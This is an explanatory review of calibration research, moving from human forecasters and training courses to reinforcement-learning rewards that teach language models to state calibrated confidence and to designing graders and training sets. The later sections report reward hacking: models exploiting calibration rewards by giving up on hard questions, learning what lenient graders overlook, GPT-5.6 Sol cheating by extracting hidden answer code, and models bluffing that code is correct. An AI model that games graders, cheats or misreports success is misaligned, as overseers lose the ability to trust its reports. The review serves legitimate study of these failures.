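In each test, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and training greatly reduced this error, by 1.05 standard deviations. But they were underconfident about the true-or-false statements before the training and more underconfident after it. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other.

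Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident. If so, it would make anyone who was already well calibrated underconfident. The course materials may be partly responsible, since they discussed overconfidence much more than underconfidence. The study had no control group, so taking the test twice could also have affected the results.

Practice can reduce underconfidence even without feedback. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports an experiment in which people were underconfident by 14.5 points on average before a task and by 6.3 points after it. Underconfidence fell significantly both in the group that received feedback and in the group that didn't.

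Other recent training studies have had mixed results on whether feedback helps. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement from either of the two training methods they tested. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) describes a football forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. This result suggests that general training can carry over to a new subject, but it comes from comparing similar students matched after the fact, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

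Haddara and Rahnev cite a 1996 review and meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, who found that feedback can improve or worsen later performance. The review covers performance in general, so it doesn't give an average effect for calibration.

### Could base rates and difficulty explain the professions instead?

Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin proposed a rival explanation in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (2002). After examining calibration data from several fields, including medicine and weather forecasting, they argued that experts judge how strongly the evidence in a particular case points to an outcome, but pay too little attention to how common the outcome is and how well that kind of evidence usually predicts it. Experts in different fields could then make the same mistake and have very different calibration curves, because both of these factors vary between fields.

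A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose an expert always starts from even odds and always puts the same trust in her evidence. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, then

Actual odds = base-rate odds × (stated odds)ᵛ

where v is how informative the evidence really is, as a fraction of what she assumes. A v of 1 means she trusts it exactly as much as she should. The table shows how often the event would happen after she says 10%, 50% or 90%.

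| Type of case | Base rate | v | After "10%" | After "50%" | After "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, predictable event | 50% | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Pneumonia in patients with a cough | 5% | 0.7 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Picking the better of two shares | 50% | 0.2 | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| Rain in Philadelphia | 18% | 1 | 2% | 18% | 66% |

The expert in the first row has learned nothing from feedback, but she is perfectly calibrated because her habits happen to suit her cases. In the second row, the same habits reproduce the 20% figure from the pneumonia clinic. If weather forecasters mostly judge common, predictable events and doctors mostly judge rare diseases from weak signs, neglect of base rates and difficulty could produce the difference in their calibration. The match with the clinic isn't strong evidence for this, because 5% and 0.7 are assumptions, and 0.7 was chosen to fit.

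The real Philadelphia forecasters don't fit the last row. About half of their 50% forecasts for the nearest period came true, not 18%, so they must have taken account of how seldom it rained. They also took account of difficulty, since they lowered their confidence for more distant periods. Pure neglect therefore can't explain the best-known example of good calibration. They may have overcome neglect through feedback, or by looking up how often it usually rains, which requires no feedback on their own forecasts.

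The evidence from medicine is mixed. The internists' confidence barely dropped on much harder cases, as Koehler and colleagues would expect. But the physicians at the pneumonia clinic gave estimates that were far too high even though they appeared to use base-rate information correctly.

Neglect of difficulty is easier to see in the laboratory. In a 1977 experiment that Stone and Opel describe, people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting told them apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people who hadn't. Those who had studied the samples were also better calibrated, but apparently only because their accuracy had risen toward the confidence they would have felt anyway. When the 1980 trainees were retested, their confidence followed difficulty no better than that of untrained people, which suggests that calibration feedback doesn't correct this neglect.

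The two explanations are compatible. Base rates and difficulty may determine which way an expert errs, while feedback affects whether she discovers the error. If so, training should show people their record and also teach them to look up base rates, as the Good Judgment Project's training did, and to check how well their evidence predicts outcomes.

### A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather

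*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows mathematically that people who know every earlier outcome when they make each judgment should always expect to be calibrated. For these forecasters, a lack of information in the outcomes can't explain why people learn so little from outcomes alone. However, their expectation of being calibrated may be wrong if their beliefs about the world are wrong.

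Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what causes them. She has to see each outcome before she makes the next forecast, and she has to choose some of her forecasts at random.

The forecaster needs to randomize in case outcomes are chosen to make her forecasts wrong. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can predict what she will say. He makes it rain whenever she is about to say less than 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. But if she chooses at random between two neighboring numbers, he has to decide on the weather before he knows which one she will announce.

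A simplified version of a later proof by Foster shows how the forecaster can use this. She forecasts only in steps of ten points, from 0% to 100%, and for each number she records how far the count of rainy days is above or below what her forecasts implied. Suppose she has said 60% on 40 days, and it rained on 30 of them instead of the expected 24, a surplus of six. She has said 70% on 50 days, and it rained on 32 instead of 35, a shortage of three. Because 0% forecasts can never have a shortage of rain and 100% forecasts can never have a surplus, the scale must contain either a number that is exactly right so far, which she can use, or a neighboring pair like this one, with a surplus at the lower number and a shortage at the higher.

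She now chooses between 60% and 70%. If it rains, saying 60% would make the surplus there worse, while saying 70% would reduce the shortage. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. She picks 70% twice as often as 60%, because the error there is half as large:

1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3

With these odds, the expected damage and the expected repair almost cancel, whether or not it rains. The small remainder depends on the ten-point gap between her forecasts. Over many days, her average error shrinks to about the size of that gap or less, and a smaller gap would reduce it further.

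The proof requires only complete records and a rule for using them, not insight into the weather. Given enough cases, people who see every outcome and remain overconfident have the information to correct themselves. Nobody could do this bookkeeping from memory, but a summary like the one the Dutch forecasters received at Zierikzee replaces much of it.

This kind of calibration, like forecaster C's, doesn't require discrimination. Foster and Vohra's method guarantees that the forecast probabilities will match the observed frequencies, but not that the forecasts will help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

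The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The forecaster needs a reasonable number of cases for each of the 11 probabilities she uses, so the method is of little use to someone who makes two important judgments a year.

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem, because waiting longer won't supply them. The college selector could use the method to become calibrated about the students she admits, but not about the applicants she rejects.

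## Can language models learn calibrated self-assessment from outcomes?

Language models can learn to state better-calibrated confidence in their own answers, but only if training scores the confidence as well as the answer. A language model generates text, such as an answer to a question or the next command in a longer task. It can also state its confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right or that the task will succeed. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the outcomes, as they would a weather forecaster's.

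Most of the training described here uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The grader is often a program that checks the answer against a key. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the higher-scoring attempts. The algorithm uses the outcome of every attempt, so unlike a bridge player, it doesn't depend on memory or record-keeping.

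### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it states 60%, 95% or 5%. The outcomes are prompt, clear and complete, but this reward doesn't favor one stated probability over another. It also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

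Confidence can still change under this kind of training, and it tends to rise. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, and it became more overconfident. These figures may be the probability the model assigned to its own text rather than a confidence level it wrote out.

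### Scoring the confidence too

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward:

Reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the model has a chance p of being right and states q, then

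Expected reward = p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

When a model has a 60% chance of success, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% earns 0.36 − 0.35² = 0.2375. A model that accurately states its chance of success, p, earns p² on average, so it also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The advantage of reporting confidence honestly appears only over many attempts. When the answer is right, stating 95% scores 0.9975 and stating 60% scores only 0.84, so a single correct answer favors overconfidence. When the answer is wrong, 95% scores −0.9025 and 60% scores −0.36. People learn little from single outcomes for the same reason, but here the training algorithm combines the scores from many attempts.

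The reward needs both parts. If it were only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, nonsense earns 0 and a calibrated attempt earns p², which is never below 0.

The balance between the parts matters as well. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that the squared error must not count for more than the correct answer does. If it counts double, a calibrated attempt earns

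p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Training would then favor nonsense on every question that the model is more likely than not to get wrong. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem, even though the logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary question sets do sometimes exploit badly designed rewards in this way.

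### What the new reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on science, mathematics and trivia.

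The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, across ten ranges of confidence. The differences aren't squared, unlike in the Brier score's calibration error. As in the medical studies, the ROC area measures discrimination, here between right and wrong answers. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Reward in training | Correct answers | Calibration gap | ROC area |
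|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 |
| Similar to training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| Similar to training | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None (original model) | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

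On familiar questions, the model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was 37 points higher than its accuracy and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 100% every time would have the same figures. Scoring the confidence as well during training removed almost the whole gap and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Much of this improvement came from learning the right overall level of confidence. The retrained model's Brier score on familiar questions was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that used forecaster C's method of always stating the base rate, here 62%, would have scored 0.235. The retrained model could therefore distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but its score was only about a tenth better.

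The training carried over to new subjects less well. The gap there was 21 points, half the original model's but still about as large as the overconfidence of the Swedish stock professionals. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, its stated probabilities for them often added up to more than 100%.

Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to reason this way, its gap on familiar questions fell from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of only nine points, even when they told it to skip this reasoning.

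### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Other groups have tried the same reward, and some found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B got 54.8% right with the combined reward and 56.9% when trained for correctness alone. For a version of Llama, another open model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss on mathematics with a newer model, which got 65.3% right with the combined reward and 64.2% without it.

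The worst result is in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. On one set of factual questions, the combined reward cut a 3-billion-parameter model's calibration gap from 53 points to nine, but also cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the reward.

A small difference in expected reward may explain why this can happen even though the best answer has the highest expected reward. On a question with a 10% chance of success, a calibrated attempt earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for nonsense. Under the correctness-only reward, the same attempt earns 0.1 on average. The incentive to try such a hard question is therefore ten times weaker and may be lost in the noise of training.

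Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that varies with the stated confidence but is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, the small model got 45.5% of the same questions right, slightly more than with the correctness-only reward, but the gap fell only to 30 points.

Ma and colleagues instead used correctness to train the reasoning and answer, and calibration to train only the stated confidence. Under a single combined reward, a correct answer with a stated confidence of 10% earns only 0.19, so a poor confidence estimate also penalizes the good reasoning behind the answer. On five sets of mathematics problems, their model was as accurate as one trained for correctness alone, and its average calibration gap was 12.8 points, compared with 43.5 before training.

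### Why models rarely state 30%

A reward can reinforce only the probabilities that a model sometimes states. Wang and colleagues had three open models answer mathematics problems ten times each and found that fewer than 5% of the probabilities they stated were below 50%. Most were one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, but outputs a confidence of 90% in 98 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. An output of 30% would receive a higher reward, but it rarely appears in the training samples. If the training algorithm samples six attempts, there is an 89% chance that all six give 90%. Those samples then provide no evidence that a lower number would have been better.

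Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects the size of each adjustment. The push that training gives to a particular number is

Push = how often the model states it × (its average reward − the average reward overall)

In the example, the squared error averages 0.57 when the model states 90% and 0.21 when it states 30%. The model states 90% on 98% of attempts and 30% on the other 2%, so its overall average is 0.98 × 0.57 + 0.02 × 0.21 ≈ 0.563, and the push toward 30% is 0.02 × (0.563 − 0.21) ≈ 0.007. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × (0.39 − 0.21) = 0.09, about 13 times as strong. Training is therefore slowest when the model almost always states its habitual number.

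A model can shrink its calibration gap by shifting between a few high confidence ratings until they are right on average, without learning which problems are hard. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with Damani's reward, its calibration gap shrank but its discrimination didn't improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The internists who diagnosed easy and hard written cases had the same fault.

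The remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues collected 50 attempts at each problem. They set each attempt's target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the attempt's own outcome, counted as 100% for a success and 0% for a failure. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for each success and 30% for each failure. The 50 targets still average 60%, the same as the success rate.

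They then trained the model to imitate these examples, with an equal number of examples for each target value. Without balancing, 61% of the targets would have been 0% or 100%, because the model solved many problems every time or never. The model imitated the reasoning only from correct attempts, so that it would learn to state low confidence without learning to make mistakes.

This preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested. With Damani's reward, the gap fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly on average. Without reinforcement learning, the preparation made discrimination worse on subjects other than mathematics.

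### Confidence before and after an attempt

A model's chance of solving a problem differs from the chance that a particular solution is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state both. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the probability it states before reasoning is 75% on every attempt. After it answers, the target is 100% for each correct answer and 0% for each wrong one.

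The first target resembles calibration feedback because it summarizes several outcomes. It is also less noisy than a single result, since averaging over eight attempts reduces the variance to an eighth, as Ma and colleagues point out.

On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration gap 52.5% smaller than that of the best method using only one confidence statement. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way also produced the smallest gap of the methods compared. Matching each statement to its own target helped most on unfamiliar subjects.

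### Which tasks fail, and which attempts?

The difference between judging a task and judging an attempt matters more when a task takes many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language model agent in a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward compared each of these probabilities with the final outcome.

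Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different calibration rewards, and a control version with no calibration reward.

| | Untrained | Control | Four calibrated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration gap, all steps | 42 points | 43 points | 5–12 points |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| ROC area, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |

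The control rules out practice as the reason for the smaller gap. Many experiments on people can't rule this out. But much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054, about the same as the worst score among the four versions.

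The ROC area is better evidence that the agent learned to distinguish between cases, but the number of steps already taken can inflate it. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but these contained only 5.7% of the steps, so failures ran about four times as long as successes on average. Late steps nearly always came from failures, so an agent could seem to foresee failure just by lowering its confidence a little at every step.

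Hathidara tested this by scoring each step only by its number, ranking earlier steps as more promising. Over whole attempts, this score predicted success at least as well as any of the trained agents did. Within the first three steps, its ROC area was 0.50, no better than chance, so step number can't explain the trained agents' advantage there.

A stricter control compares the agent's confidence at the same step of different attempts at the same task. If one attempt at finding and cleaning a mug succeeds and another fails, the agent should be more confident at step ten of the successful attempt. Training produced no detectable improvement on this measure. The agent had become better at recognizing early which tasks it was likely to fail, but when Hathidara measured this ability to rank tasks separately, it clearly improved in only one of the four versions.

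The agent might still have learned something about individual attempts without the comparisons detecting it. Only tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed could show such learning, and each comparison in the first three steps had only seven to 13 of them. In a second simulated environment, training helped the agent distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but not over whole attempts.

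Recognizing a task that an agent usually fails lets its supervisor give the task to someone else, while recognizing a failing attempt would let the agent start again. Training made the agent's early confidence estimates somewhat more useful. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Feedback from search and from running code

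Agents also receive feedback during a task, before anyone grades the result. Xuan and colleagues tested how two kinds of tool affected the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model. The model could search for information to answer factual questions, or write and run code to solve mathematics problems. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
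|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question. The model can then treat finding any text as evidence that its answer is right.

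Even when it used code, the model was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, since the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Testing both tools on the same questions would separate the two effects.

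Xuan and colleagues reduced overconfidence in search agents by training them with a calibration reward. On unfamiliar factual questions, the reward cut the calibration gap from 61 points to 19 for a small model and from 44 to 15 for a model with 7 billion parameters, without reducing accuracy.

These agents had trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, where search results are more predictable than on the live web. When Xuan and colleagues connected them to a commercial web search service, the agents remained better calibrated than those trained only for correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same: 76.2% for both versions of the small model, and 71.0% against 70.3% for the larger one. The live test used the same kind of short factual question as the training, so it shows that the training carried over to a new source of information, but not whether it would carry over to a new kind of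 task.

### Real events and more capable models

Tan and colleagues mention event forecasting as another use for stated confidence. The same rewards could score a model's forecasts of elections or prices, but the outcomes would arrive much more slowly than those of a mathematics problem. A computer can store each forecast exactly, so the delay wouldn't distort the model's record. But developers might change the model before an outcome arrived, and the feedback would then apply to an older version.

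Developers could avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the period covered by the model's training text. They would have to make sure that no later article in the training data revealed the results. They would also need events from many periods, because thousands of questions about one month can amount to only a few independent outcomes, as with the finance chiefs who all missed the same market crash.

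The models in these experiments are also much less capable than the best commercial ones. Most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest has 30 billion. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini as part of the evidence that reinforcement learning often harms calibration or increases false answers. These reports suggest that larger models can have the same problem, but they aren't evidence that a calibration reward would correct it as well as it does in small models. A more capable model might be better at recognizing its mistakes or at finding ways to exploit the reward.

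## How should a training environment be built so that a model can learn to judge its own work?

A training environment should define success clearly, grade every attempt, and keep the tasks that the model fails. Developers also have to check the grader, because a model trained on its grades learns how often its work will pass, which may be much more often than the work is right.

The table lists a design choice for each condition from the human evidence. All five assume that training scores the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. "Inference" marks a choice that makes sense given the human evidence or the arithmetic, but that no experiment covered here has tested by training similar models with and without it.

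| Condition | Design choice | Check | Tested on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many related cases | Use many tasks of each kind, with several attempts at each | Count the outcomes at each stated confidence, by kind of task | Repeated attempts: yes. Number of related tasks needed: inference |
| Timely outcomes | Grade attempts before the model changes much | Record which version of the model made each attempt | Inference |
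| A clear definition of success | State every requirement the grader enforces, and whether shortcuts count | Have a stronger grader re-mark a random sample | For solving tasks: yes. For confidence: inference |
| Outcomes for every attempt | Keep failed attempts and impossible tasks | Compare success rates before and after any filtering | Inference, though calibration training has worked with unanswerable questions included |
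| Training tasks that resemble later use | Match the later mix of subjects, difficulty, tools and vagueness | Test calibration on kinds of task kept out of training | Loss on unfamiliar tasks: yes. Benefit of matching: inference |

### What a lenient grader teaches

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader passes all of those but also 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 60 pass because they are right and 12 pass by mistake. The squared-error score is best on average when the stated confidence equals the pass rate, so the model's confidence settles at 72%.

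If the model learns what the grader overlooks and gets 80% of its wrong work passed, the pass rate rises to 60 + 32 = 92%. The model's confidence rises to match, but it solves no more tasks than before. It is perfectly calibrated when judged by the grader's verdicts, just as the typhoid doctor seemed to be when judged by the feedback he received.

In general,

Pass rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w

where s is the true success rate, r is the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and w is the share of wrong work that it passes.

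The two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall pass rate. If the grader in the first example also rejected 20% of correct work, the pass rate would be 48% + 12% = 60%, which equals the true rate. But the pass rate would be 75% on easy tasks, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 40% on hard tasks, where it is right 20% of the time. The model would learn to be underconfident about easy tasks and overconfident about hard ones.

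A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards:

s = (pass rate − w) / (1 − r − w)

In the first example, this gives (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to each verdict. A pass counts as 1, but a fail counts as −0.3 / 0.7 ≈ −0.43 instead of 0, so the average is 0.6. Scoring the model's stated confidence against these corrected values should bring it back to 60%. Nobody seems to have tried this. Cai and colleagues used the correction to train models to solve mathematics problems and didn't measure stated confidence.

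The correction fails when error rates vary by task. Suppose half the tasks have thorough tests, which pass 10% of wrong work, and half have thin tests, which pass 50%. If the model is right 60% of the time on both, its pass rates are 64% and 80%. Correcting both with the average error rate of 30% gives estimated accuracies of 49% and 71%. These average to the correct 60%, but the model would learn to be more confident on the tasks with thin tests.

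Error rates can also change during training. Suppose the developer measures w, the share of wrong work that passes, at 30%, and the model then learns to get 80% of its wrong work passed. If 60% of its work is right, 92% will pass, and the old correction will lower that figure only to 89%.

A rough correction for the grader's errors may be enough if accuracy is the only goal. Cai and colleagues simulated a grader that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and also passed 20% of wrong ones. A small model trained on the uncorrected verdicts got 17.6% of test problems right. With the two corrections they tested, it got 31.2% and 31.9%. Calibration needs a more accurate correction, because it depends on the size of the reward and not just on which answers earn more.

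### How often are graders wrong?

An error rate of 30% is plausible. Cai and colleagues cite research in which more than 38% of the mathematics answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. They also cite research in which language models acting as graders passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

Coding tasks have the same problem, even in carefully checked collections. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least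 six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the set.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required something that was not in the task description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed.

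OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer can easily miss this fault because it causes no visible failure.

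These collections are for testing models, and training collections usually get less scrutiny. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used two language models to audit a training collection called SWE-Gym, and accepted a suspected error only if running code reproduced it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, a test rejected correct fixes. They also examined 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests on a set of tasks that had survived this audit. At least 26% of these fixes were wrong, and the two models could not agree that another 37% were right.

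A model that learns to judge its work by predicting test results underrates that work if the tests are too strict and overrates it if they are too lenient. In Zhang and colleagues' data, such a model could correctly predict that each of those 1,854 fixes would pass, even though at least a quarter of them were wrong.

### Does cheating count as success?

Even a perfect record of what the model did doesn't establish whether it succeeded. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

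| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The attempts were the same in all three cases, and only the definition of success changed.

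In training, the choice of how to score cheating attempts would also affect what the model learns. If cheating counts as success, the model is rewarded for it, and its confidence rises toward the 92% in the earlier example. Leaving cheating attempts out makes the feedback selective, and it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures seems best, and is METR's usual practice. But a grader can only fail the cheating it detects, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the grader misses.

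Rewards can also encourage false claims of success when the grader has no way to check them. A test can show that a program is broken but can't prove that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge short Python functions. Answering "correct" always earned a reward b. Answering "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also supplied an input that made the function fail. On a buggy function, if the model can find such an input with probability p, the honest answer pays better when

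p × r > b

In the experiments, no model ended up mostly bluffing when the honest answer earned more reward than the bluff at the start of training. When the bluff earned more, most models ended up mostly bluffing unless they improved quickly enough at finding bugs. Rewarding the honest answer too much caused the opposite fault, and when it earned three times as much as the bluff, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. A coding agent rewarded for reporting "done" could have the same incentive to bluff.

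### Why failed and impossible tasks must stay

If training leaves out the tasks a model can't do, it includes no cases where the model should state very low confidence. Suppose 25% of the model's later tasks are impossible for it and it succeeds at 60% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 45%. If developers remove the impossible tasks from training, its success rate in training will be 60%. Unless it can recognize impossible tasks without training on them, it will later be overconfident by 15 points on average and by 60 points on the impossible ones.

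Many common training recipes remove tasks that the model fails on every attempt. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards such tasks. Adding this step raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single step in the recipe.

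Recipes for coding agents also often filter tasks by how often attempts succeed. *SWE-Master* (2026) tries each task 3 to 12 times and keeps only tasks with both successes and failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing tasks on which all or most attempts fail.

Other recipes keep at least some tasks on which every attempt fails. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples tasks evenly across success rates from 0% to 80%. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) combines about 5,000 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed with 1,000 on which all four attempts failed. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes SRPO, a method that keeps tasks on which every attempt fails because the model may solve some of them later.

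Recipes like DAPO discard tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the algorithm can't learn from identical scores. That reason mostly disappears once training also scores confidence. If eight attempts at an impossible task all fail, an attempt that stated 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, and one that stated 20% has an error of 0.04. The algorithm can learn from this difference, provided the model sometimes states low confidence. A developer who adds a calibration reward to such a recipe should therefore change the filter too.

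Removing the tasks that a model always solves makes it underconfident, because its training then includes too few cases where near-certainty is justified.

A task that a model never solves may be broken. In one of Zhang and colleagues' training sets, the model failed 77 tasks in all eight attempts, and 57 of them (74%) had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Keeping broken tasks would teach the model to doubt correct work, so developers should audit never-solved tasks before deciding whether to keep them. Sometimes a small repair is enough. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from zero in eight attempts to seven.

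A few failures don't prove that a task is impossible, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. To be sure that a task is impossible, a developer can take a solvable one and remove information that the model needs, as Damani and colleagues did with their factual questions. The developer should vary how the information is removed, or the model may learn to detect signs of editing instead of recognizing that it lacks the information it needs.

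Recognizing an impossible task is useful only if the model can act on that knowledge. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that models can learn from outcomes alone when to fall back on a safe action, while largely keeping their ability to solve tasks. But simply giving partial credit for the safe action did not work reliably.

### Auditing the grader at random

A developer can estimate a grader's error rates by sending a random sample of attempts to a stronger and more expensive grader, such as a group of engineers or a much larger set of tests. The sample should include both passes and fails. In the first example, about one pass in six would be wrong (12 of 72). After the model learns to exploit the grader, about one pass in three would be wrong (32 of 92). Repeating the audit during training would reveal this increase, which a developer tracking only the pass rate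 would mistake for progress.

A random sample of 1,000 attempts would contain about 400 wrong ones, enough to estimate a 30% error rate to within about 4.5 points. If the developer wants a separate estimate for each of ten kinds of task, each kind has only about 40 wrong attempts, and the margin grows to 14 points. Correcting for error rates that vary by task therefore requires a much larger sample.

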